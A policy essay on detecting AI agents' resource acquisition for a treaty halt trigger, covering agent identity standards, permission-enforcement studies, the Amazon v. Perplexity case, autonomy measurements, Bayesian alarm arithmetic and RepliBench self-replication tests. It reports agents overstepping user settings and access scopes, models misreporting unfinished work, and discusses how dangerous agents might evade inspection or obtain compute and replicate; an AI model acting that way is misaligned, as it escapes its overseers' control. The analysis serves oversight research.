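Logs of borrowed sessions would be far more useful if agents had to identify themselves. Several bodies are working on agent identification, and much of what they propose relies on older standards written for people and ordinary software. A treaty could refer to the published standards now, but the parts specific to agents are mostly unfinished.

| Document or product | Status | Use to an inspector |
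|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and Token Exchange | Published standards (2012 and 2020) | Limited tokens, with separate entries for user and actor |
| OpenID Connect | Published standard (2014) | Evidence of who logged in |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Published standard (2024) | Lets software sign its web requests |
| OAuth 2.1 | Draft as of February 2026 | Updates OAuth; MCP's authorisation rules follow it |
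| NIST concept paper | Draft for comment (February 2026) | Lists questions, sets no requirements |
| OpenID Foundation white paper | Published (October 2025), but not a standard | Explains where current standards fall short |
| Entra Agent ID | Commercial product | Marks registered agents in a customer's directory |

In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could identify agents, link them to the people they act for, limit their access and log what they do (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST also asked the public some questions that a treaty inspector would ask, such as how to make an agent's log tamper-proof, how to tie each action to a human's authorisation, and how to give an agent the least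 access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

The project would start with agents inside organisations, where managers can see both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. That is a sensible starting point for a standards project, but it leaves out the kind of agent most relevant to a halt trigger, one that comes from outside the organisation with an account nobody can explain.

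Progress since then has been slow. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk by one of the concept paper's authors. The listing dates the talk 10 November 2026, nine months after the paper, and still describes the demonstration project as "planned".

In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, the non-profit body behind OpenID Connect, published a white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. It argues that existing standards work reasonably well when one agent acts for one user inside one organisation, but less well when agents cross between organisations, hand tasks to other agents, or keep running long after the user has left. The paper recommends explicit delegation instead of impersonation, so that requests to a service always identify both the user and the agent. It is guidance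 and doesn't include a test that a company could pass or fail.

Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft announced in May 2025, is a working example. Entra is the directory that many employers use to manage staff logins. With Agent ID, an employer registers each agent under its own identity and names a sponsor, the person or group responsible for it. The agent can act for a particular user through a delegated token or under its own authority. If it needs something that only user accounts can have, such as a mailbox, the employer can give it a user account linked to its agent identity. Microsoft's login records mark these identities as agents, and an administrator can switch them off.

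An inspector with access to an employer's Entra logs could therefore tell a registered agent from a member of staff. But the logs belong to the employer, and the scheme identifies only registered agents. If an employee opens the company's systems in a browser with a built-in agent, such as Comet, the agent's actions appear under the employee's name.

Public websites need some other way to recognise agents, and signed requests are the most promising one. OpenAI signs the web requests that ChatGPT agent makes, so a site can check that they really came from OpenAI. In 2025, an Internet Engineering Task Force group began work on Web Bot Auth, a common method for automated visitors to identify themselves, and Visa's protocol for recognising shopping agents uses the same approach. A valid signature is good evidence that an agent is present, but an inspector can conclude almost nothing from a missing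 one, because people's browsers don't sign their requests and neither would an agent trying to hide.

### How well products enforce users' limits

A permission record is useful only if the product follows its settings. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested this on five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

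The researchers tested each product as a user would, in late May and early June 2026. They set it up in a clean environment with a new account and looked at which permissions it offered. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a local folder. Then they asked for tasks the agent should be able to do, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent still had access. They reran any test that gave a surprising result in a fresh session.

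- **ChatGPT's chat mode** asked for approval of every action that a permission covered. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or approve anything in advance.
- **ChatGPT's agent mode** had no permission settings for its remote browser. It freely did things that needed permission in chat mode, including opening Gmail.
- **Codex** asked the user by default. The user could have an AI model review actions instead, but that choice then applied to every tool in the session.
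- **Claude** offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking.
- **Claude Cowork** kept folder permissions in old sessions. A user who reopened one found the permission still active, despite a warning that suggested otherwise, and the app had no way to revoke it.

The Claude result matters most for a trigger. Michael and Roesner reproduced it at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked Claude why it hadn't sought approval, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. That is a fairly reasonable reading of a request to draft an email, and an unsent draft does little harm. But the technical log recorded that the action required no approval, although the user's setting said that it did, so an inspector who checked only the log would find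 nothing wrong. A permission record therefore has to keep the user's settings separately from the product's later decisions about them.

The study covers two companies and a handful of tasks, and the products change often, so drafters can't get a reliable failure rate from it. It does show that some limits failed repeatedly under normal use, without anyone attacking the agent. If a trigger treated every action beyond a user's setting as unauthorised acquisition, design faults like these would cause false alarms, probably many given how many people use the products.

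Researchers have proposed stricter systems. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21, of which 12 enforce permissions without leaving the decision to an AI model. None combines this kind of enforcement with both formally defined rules and little work for the user, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial products are better at letting users do this, but they tend to ask for approval so often that users may stop reading the requests. If someone approves forty requests in a day, the record of the last approval is probably weak evidence of consent.

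### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user's settings don't bind a website's owner, even if they are perfectly enforced. Amazon's lawsuit over Comet is the clearest example so far of users and a site owner disagreeing about what an agent may access.

Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Comet's agent shopped there anyway, using the accounts of customers who asked it to. Amazon could have blocked the agent if it had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The court found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization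 by Amazon".

Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarises Perplexity's position that an agent inherits its user's permissions. In court, Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that, unlike Safari, Comet's agent chooses its own steps and takes directions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

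On 4 August, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity, but on a narrower point. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the panel considered the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It therefore reasoned that the customer had accessed Amazon with the agent's help. The panel cancelled the order against Perplexity and sent the case back to the district court.

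In this ruling, the panel didn't decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal, because it stopped at the question of who had accessed the computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel as saying it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those customers.

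The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but Constantin reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions the customers had agreed to. The courts have therefore not settled whether these visits are permitted.

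The ruling also depends on technical details that have little to do with danger. Cooley notes that the result might change if an AI company's servers communicated directly with the website, or if the company had more control over the agent. Comet runs on the customer's computer, whereas Operator and ChatGPT agent launched with browsers that ran on OpenAI's servers. If a customer ordered the same kettle through Comet and through one of OpenAI's agents, a court might find that the customer accessed Amazon in the first case and OpenAI did in the second. A halt trigger that borrowed the word "access" from hacking law would depend on the same details.

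### Naming who gave permission

At least three parties can grant or refuse an agent permission to use an account, and they often disagree. A trigger that exempts "sanctioned" access has to specify which party's permission counts.

| Case | Account holder | Service | Agent's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet shops on Amazon for a customer | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Claude drafts an email under "Needs approval" | Asked for the draft, but also asked to approve it | Permits, through a token | Permits, through the product's own decision |
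| The 2024 computer-use agent registers a web domain because its user asked | Permits | Probably permits | Discourages |
| An agent opens a free email account unasked | Nobody asked for it | Permits, unless its terms exclude agents | Depends on the product |

If a trigger required the service's permission, any large website could change whether it fires by editing its terms. A Muse purchase that went through on Amazon on a Saturday would have counted as a violation by the Monday, though Muse had not changed. Amazon also has commercial reasons to object, since it sells sponsored places in its search results, which an agent can ignore, and has shopping agents of its own. Its refusal may be legitimate, but it is weak evidence that Muse or Comet is seeking power.

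The account holder's permission is a better main test. Comet passes it, but an agent that uses credentials nobody gave it would still fail. For a new account, the test would be whether the agent's owner asked for it to be opened. The test is weak when the account holder is an AI company running its own model on its own systems, because the company could approve almost anything to avoid a halt. The agreement would then need someone outside the company to approve the permission, or at least to see it before the agent used it.

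The record should still include refusals by services, mainly because of what an agent might do after one. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how Comet's agent identified itself after Amazon first blocked it. If Perplexity's staff did that, it was a business decision and is weak evidence about the model. An agent that changed its own identification to get past a block, without being asked, would be much stronger evidence of power-seeking. The website's log would look the same in both cases, so the record also has to include who decided to get around the refusal.

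## Measuring how much freedom users give agents

A permission record describes one product or one agent. If "unduly" means "beyond what is normal", a drafter also needs to know the deployment norm, which is what people permit agents in ordinary commercial use to hold and do at a given time. A drafter could measure this norm by what products allow, what users switch on, or what agents then do, and these measures can give very different results.

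In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve every file change and command by default, though they could turn these checks off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval and blocks actions it classes as risky.

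Estimates of how much freedom users give agents depend on which settings are measured. Default settings stayed the same from March until 14 August, when they changed substantially. Users' own settings had already been loosening for months, while the loosest setting available did not change. Auto mode also makes "unapproved" sessions harder to count, because no person approves the actions but something still checks them.

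### Anthropic's February 2026 study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers what users enable and what agents do. The data came from Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions, and from its public API, which other firms use to build products on its models. On the API, it could see only individual tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or sending a message. Claude labelled the records because privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

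| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
| Median turn (work between a prompt and the next stop) | About 45 seconds, fairly stable |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeded | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 in early January 2026, then somewhat lower |
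| API tool calls with some safeguard | 80% |
| API tool calls with a human apparently in the loop | 73% |
| API tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

The API figures come from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. People were less involved in more complex work. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models weren't the only cause and that users were also learning to trust the agent with more.

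In the study, when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%). It stopped to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access 12% of the time, and to ask for approval before acting 11% of the time.

The 12% figure is the study's closest measure of resource acquisition, and it is mildly reassuring because an agent that lacks a password and asks for one is behaving well. But it covers only the times Claude stopped, so it doesn't show how often Claude lacked access and worked around the restriction without asking. Anthropic later described an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access and it chose a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked. A drafter setting a baseline for that kind of behaviour would need to know how often agents lack access and how often they then ask for it.

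### What the study can't show

Auto-approval may rise with experience partly because of which users stay. The chart includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run without approval from the start. New users also had to approve each action by default, so some of the rise comes from people finding the auto-approve setting.

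The user base also doubled between January and mid-February, when the longest turns got shorter. Anthropic suggests that newcomers changed the mix and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work, but it can't separate these causes.

When staff checked Claude's labels against internal data, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore an upper bound, although a customer's staff might also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

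For a halt trigger, the API study's worst limitation is that it treats each tool call separately. An agent might open an account, add money to it and rent a server, and the study would see only three ordinary calls. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions isn't very reassuring either, because it leaves out most resource acquisition, which the owner can reverse by closing the account and cancelling the server.

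The study is also weakest on the behaviour that matters most for a trigger to catch. Its most autonomous groups of tool calls include credential theft "disguised as legitimate development" and cryptocurrency trading for profit. Anthropic believes many of the alarming groups were security tests, and it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It also left out any group with too few calls or customers, which protects privacy but would hide a rare new behaviour. The data come from one provider, and software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls.

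### Newer figures

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford dataset that outsiders can check, contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. Among the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes, which fits the broad pattern in Anthropic's study of many short turns and a few very long ones. Other results match less well. Claude stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic's study had suggested. The developers are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

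OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of individual Codex users had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model made the estimates from a 0.1% sample of users. This figure reflects how hard the tasks are, whereas Anthropic's turn length measures elapsed time, so the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI also reports that its heaviest internal users ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only because many agents ran at once. A limit on how long one agent may work unsupervised would not account for agents running in parallel.

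The normal level of freedom depends heavily on whose agents are counted. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, against 63% at outside organisations and 16.5% for individual users. A trigger based on what is normal at an AI company will allow far more than one based on what is normal for the public.

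*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the latest edition of a public survey of agents, covers 30 products from many developers. According to the AI Agent Index website, chat agents sit at levels 1 to 3 on the Index's autonomy scale, which goes up to level 5, and browser agents sit at levels 4 to 5. Business agents are at level 1 or 2 during design but at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, so an inspection limited to the design stage would underestimate their autonomy. The Index relies on public information and letters to developers, so it can describe what products allow but has little information on what users switch on.

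### Do experienced users stop supervising?

Even a perfect measurement would not show whether a looser norm is sensible. The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks much of the loosening is a mistake. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, he applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation breaks a safety rule, gets away with it, and comes to treat the breach as normal. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. According to the U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*, engineers knew that the O-ring seals were eroding, but earlier launches had seemed successful, and in 1986 managers overruled the engineers' concerns and launched.

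Rehberger argues that companies let language models take consequential actions even though the models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads. Mostly nothing goes wrong. Teams then relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Unlike Pauly's fisheries scientists, these teams may remember the old rule but no longer believe in it.

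Uneventful use is some evidence that an agent is safe, but less than it seems. If a user has had n independent sessions without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate (at 95% confidence) is roughly 3/n. After 750 clean sessions, that is 0.4%, or one session in 250, which is far too high for an agent that can reach a company's bank account. This estimate also depends on the user noticing any failure and on future sessions resembling past ones, and an attacker can make future sessions different.

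Anthropic interprets the same loosening more favorably. Its experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, so they may have moved from checking each step to watching the whole job, as people do when supervising a competent colleague. However, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who interrupt for those reasons are paying attention to the work, but they may not be watching what the agent can access.

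A newer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), gives the kinder reading less support. Of the 203 developers surveyed, all of whom use coding agents, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The survey found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it elsewhere. They tended to approve actions with less scrutiny and didn't use more safeguards. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were careless more often than others (70% against 43%). The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative. The survey also doesn't rule out the kind of supervision Anthropic has in mind, since 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

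The best evidence against Rehberger is an experiment Anthropic commissioned, which suggests that users gave up a safeguard that barely worked. Anthropic reports that 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission prompt had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to care, and Anthropic was making the case for a product change. Still, real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Replacing their approval with a decent automated check may well be an improvement, but it doesn't help in sessions that run with no checks.

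*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve actions as a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate. A norm that counts every approved action as supervised will therefore look stricter than it is.

### When only the mix of users changes

An average can also shift when nobody changes their habits. Suppose newcomers auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%, roughly as in Anthropic's study. If experienced users run a share w of all sessions, the overall rate is 40w + 20(1 − w) per cent. The session counts below are invented.

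| | Newcomers' sessions | Experienced users' sessions | Overall auto-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 at 20% | 1,000 at 40% | 30% |
| February, same habits | 3,000 at 20% | 1,000 at 40% | 25% |
| February, looser habits | 3,000 at 22% | 1,000 at 42% | 27% |

When users' habits stay the same, the rate falls by five points only because newcomers arrived. The last row is more worrying because both groups have become less careful, yet the overall rate is still three points lower than in January. A moving baseline that used this average would tighten while both groups were loosening their permissions.

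The usual remedy is to keep January's mix of users and apply February's rates to it. That gives half of 22% plus half of 42%, or 32%, which correctly shows a two-point rise. But a fixed mix goes out of date, and it also matters if newcomers end up using most agents. An agreement would need both the fixed-mix figure and the actual overall rate, along with the rates for each group.

Changes in the mix of users and tasks have probably affected real data. Between April and September 2026, the Stanford dataset grew from 205 code repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Baumann and colleagues report all these changes, but we can't tell from the totals alone how much of the improvement came from better agents. The mix of people may matter more than the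 mix of tasks. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

### What an agreement would need to collect

These figures measure time, approvals and difficulty because companies wanted to know about those. They don't include the money, accounts or computing power that agents gained, so the parties to an agreement would have to ask for those numbers directly.

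| Norm | What to report | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| What products allow | The default and the loosest setting for each product version | Buy the product and test it |
| What users switch on | Share of sessions under each setting, by product and by users' experience | Audit a random sample of logs, and survey users |
| What agents do | Resources gained per thousand sessions, and whether the user granted them, the agent asked for them, or neither | Compare sampled logs with payment, cloud and account records |

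Providers hold most of this data, so they would have to do most of the reporting. Voluntary reporting won't be enough. Only 23% of the companies that the AI Agent Index contacted had responded by publication, and only four of the 30 agents received substantive comments. For OpenClaw and other software that people run themselves, governments would have to rely on surveys.

The reports should separate coding, browser, payment and business agents, and distinguish interactive sessions from unattended ones. Unattended sessions are easy to overlook. For example, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive sessions but excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. AI companies' internal agents also need their own category, since they may be the first to use a new model and the least representative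 of agents used elsewhere.

Annual reports would be too slow, because at the pace of mid-2026 the share of Claude Code users with allow-rules would rise about 13 points in a quarter. Monthly figures seem reasonable, along with immediate notice of any change to a default, since a change like the one on 14 August can alter millions of sessions before the next report.

The hardest part of measuring users' permissions is verifying the figures. The Next Web points out that every number on Codex's adoption comes from OpenAI, which also sells it, and a company would have a stronger motive to distort its figures if they could help set a halt threshold. Outsiders can learn a little on their own. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks 177,000 publicly listed agent tools, which shows what people are building for agents to do, but not what any user permits. To measure that, inspectors would need access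 to sampled logs. They could also test whether human reviewers catch bad requests by adding harmless but wrong ones to the approval queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers reject.

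## Calculating what an agent's resource acquisition reveals

Here, an agent is dangerous if it would use what it gains to escape its owner's control, and ordinary if it wouldn't. When an agent opens an account, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is dangerous from three numbers: how common dangerous agents are, how often they open accounts, and how often ordinary agents do. An inspector would need these numbers even with complete figures on what agents hold and do.

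### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probability of something with the probability of its opposite. If one agent in 10,000 is dangerous, the odds that a randomly chosen agent is dangerous are 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after an observation:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the agent is dangerous than if it is ordinary. For resource acquisition, it is the share of dangerous agents that acquire resources divided by the share of ordinary agents that do. Odds of a to b equal a probability of a / (a + b).

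A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds that an agent is dangerous unchanged, however alarming the event looks. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the ordinary agents' rate, because at most all dangerous agents do the thing in question. If 20% of ordinary agents do something, seeing an agent do it can multiply the odds by at most five.

### A million agents

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies run a million agents, of which 100 are dangerous. Over a year, half of the dangerous agents acquire a new resource, but only 0.1% of the ordinary ones do, because people rarely give agents anything. Inspectors who treated every acquisition as an alarm would flag 50 dangerous agents and about 1,000 ordinary ones, so about 4.8% of the alarms would be real. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001, or 500, which raises the odds that an agent is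 dangerous from 1 to 9,999 to roughly 1 to 20.

Now suppose companies start selling agents with wallets and logins, and 20% of ordinary agents acquire a new resource each year. The inspectors still catch 50 dangerous agents, but they also flag nearly 200,000 ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.5, and only about one alarm in 4,000 (0.025%) is real, even though the dangerous agents haven't changed. They would presumably receive more grants too, but even if all 100 acquired something, only 0.05% of alarms would be real.

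An obvious fix is to ignore anything an agent received through a grant. Suppose 20% of dangerous agents and 0.05% of ordinary agents acquire something outside any grant. Ordinary agents might do this because of a software fault, an unclear instruction or a clumsy attempt to finish a job. The likelihood ratio is then 400, and about 3.8% of alarms are real, almost the same share as before agents had wallets.

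The narrower trigger also misses more dangerous agents. The inspectors now catch 20 and miss 80, up from 50 missed before. The additional 30 acquired resources only through grants, which the trigger no longer counts. A drafter who looked only at the share of alarms that were real would think the trigger worked nearly as well as before.

A trigger could instead count only acquisitions above a set limit, which fits the reading of "unduly" as "beyond what is normal". The calculation is the same, except that the two rates are now the share of dangerous agents and the share of ordinary agents that exceed the limit.

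### Agents that can get what they want through grants

The example so far assumes that dangerous agents keep breaking the rules as often as before, but they may not need to. If an agent's owner has already given it a funded wallet and a cloud account, stealing a password gains it less and carries the same risk of discovery. A capable agent might also get a bigger budget by giving its owner a plausible reason.

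Suppose that for this reason only 2% of dangerous agents go outside their grants, instead of 20%. The inspectors then flag two dangerous agents and about 500 ordinary ones, so about 0.4% of alarms are real.

| Trigger and circumstances | Likelihood ratio | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Dangerous agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any acquisition, when few agents have grants | 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% | 50 |
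| Any acquisition, when grants are common | 2.5 | 50 | 199,980 | 0.025% | 50 |
| Acquisitions outside grants | 400 | 20 | 500 | 3.8% | 80 |
| Acquisitions outside grants, when dangerous agents seldom need them | 40 | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 98 |

The signal therefore weakens as grants spread, for two reasons. Ordinary agents acquire more, which a drafter can largely correct for by excluding granted resources. Dangerous agents also have less reason to acquire resources beyond their grants, and the exclusion doesn't correct for that.

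Grants might also make ordinary agents better behaved, since an agent with a working login doesn't need to get around the login page. If their false alarm rate also fell tenfold, to 0.005%, there would be about 50 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were real would return to 3.8%. But the inspectors would still miss 98 out of 100 dangerous agents. The share of real alarms and the number of missed agents can change independently, so an agreement would need estimates of both.

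One reasonable objection to the 2% figure is that an owner can revoke a grant, so an agent that wanted lasting power would eventually need something its owner couldn't take back, such as money in a wallet only the agent controlled. A dangerous agent might stay within its grants for a long time and then suddenly exceed them. If so, acquisitions the owner couldn't cancel should keep a higher likelihood ratio than an unrequested email account. They might also come too late for a halt to do much good.

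### When a halt is worth its cost

A 3.8% chance that an alarm is real sounds low, but whether it justifies a halt depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, F the cost of a false halt, and M the harm that a halt would prevent if the danger were real. Halting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is as bad as a false halt, halting is justified only when p, the probability that the danger is real, exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 1% if missing a danger is 99 times as bad.

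The break-even point equals the number of false alarms for each real one in the table. When few agents had grants, acting on an alarm was worthwhile if a missed danger did more than 20 times as much harm as a false halt. The figure rises to about 4,000 when every agent has grants and the trigger counts everything. Excluding grants lowers it to 25, or to 250 if dangerous agents seldom need to break the rules.

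Suppose a false halt costs $20 billion and a missed danger $1 trillion, again invented figures. The threshold is then just under 2%. The trigger that excludes grants passes at 3.8% but fails at 0.4%. But if stopping training would prevent the harm only a quarter of the time, M falls to $250 billion and the threshold rises to 7.4%, which none of the four rows reaches.

Narrowing a trigger reduces false alarms but also misses more dangerous agents. When grants are common, the trigger that counts everything catches 30 more dangerous agents than the one that excludes grants, but it raises nearly 199,500 more false alarms. If each false alarm does harm F and each missed agent does harm M, then at these rates excluding grants is the best choice when M is between 25 and about 6,650 times F. The broad trigger is better above that range, and having no trigger is better below it.

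People disagree about M by far more than a factor of 25. Someone who thinks a missed danger could mean human extinction will accept an almost worthless alarm, or decide not to wait for one. The immediate halt that Scher and colleagues call for makes sense on that view, while Amodei presumably gives F more weight. Better measurement of agents could narrow a disagreement about p, but it would do little to resolve the disagreement about M.

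Nobody can halt training 500 times a year, and each false halt would make governments less willing to obey the next one. It would make more sense for an alarm to start an investigation, which is far less disruptive than a halt and so is worthwhile at a much lower p.

Suppose half of the dangerous agents tried to hide what they had acquired, but only 1% of the ordinary ones did. If investigators check for this, 10 of the 20 real alarms and 5 of the 500 false ones remain, so two thirds are now real. The check also misses 10 more dangerous agents, for a total of 90. This calculation multiplies likelihood ratios, which is valid only if acquisition and concealment are independent among agents of the same kind. If the software fault that gave an ordinary agent an account also deleted the log entry, the second check would add little.

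### RepliBench and the identity check

Giving an agent resources also changes what a capability test shows. Luca Righetti's point that a model is probably safe if it fails such a test holds only if the model would need the tested capability to do harm. An agent may not need that capability if its owner has already given it an account.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could replicate autonomously, meaning copy themselves across the internet and keep running without human control. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They broke autonomous replication down into the abilities a model would need, using a version of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail. This produced four domains, which they divided into 20 task families and 86 tasks.

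| What the model would have to do | Example task |
|---|---|
| Obtain money or computing power | Open an Amazon cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks |
| Obtain its own weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
| Replicate onto other computers | Deploy a copy that can then deploy another copy |
| Keep its access | Set up a system for controlling a network of machines |

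The researchers ran the tests in a closed environment and, where possible, replaced outside companies such as cloud providers with simulations. They tested each ability separately and never asked a model to carry out the whole replication process. According to UK AISI's *RepliBench* blog post, failing some of the tasks can therefore support a claim that a model probably can't replicate, but passing them all wouldn't prove that it can.

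Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models in the paper, scoring above 50% on 15 of the 20 families and on the hardest versions of 9. The scores use "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is generous to the model, because if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time will solve a task within ten attempts about half the time. Pass@10 is still a sensible measure of danger where an agent can keep trying, but not where one failed attempt would get it caught.

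Models did well on the parts of resource acquisition that involve a clear procedure. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent suitably sized machines and handle cryptocurrency payments. Some also persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at Know Your Customer (KYC) checks, which banks and other companies use to confirm a customer's identity. The task was to fool a simple version of one with an invented identity document and a matching selfie. Many models tried to draw the document with basic graphics code, with poor results. UK AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers", although it expected scores to rise as image generators improved.

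Some models failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. A few detected that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others skipped steps that seemed unethical or reported finishing work they hadn't started. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a model might still do in real use what it declined to do in the test.

In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. They were best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto other machines and keeping access. AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. It also warned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect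 score wouldn't show that a model could replicate or would try to.

The RepliBench results no longer reflect what models can do. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete the whole process in simplified tests. RepliBench is still a useful example of how a test score can fail to reflect a real barrier.

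If a 2025 model always fails the identity check, its user can open a cloud account, pass the check with a real passport, and give the agent the login. The agent can then rent computers under a verified name, even though its weights are the same and it would get the same score if tested again. AISI's term for this user is "human enabler". In 2025 that might have suggested an accomplice, but it now describes any customer who connects an account to an agent. An agent may also be able to avoid the check without a user's help by buying computing power from sellers that don't require an account.

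The effect on overall risk can be large because a model needs all four abilities to replicate. Suppose its chance of success is 5% at obtaining resources and 50% in each of the other three domains, and that these chances are independent. Its chance of replicating is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. If an owner supplies the resources, the chance is 12.5%, twenty times higher, with no change in the model. These numbers are invented too, and RepliBench's scores shouldn't replace them, since its tasks are easier than their real equivalents.

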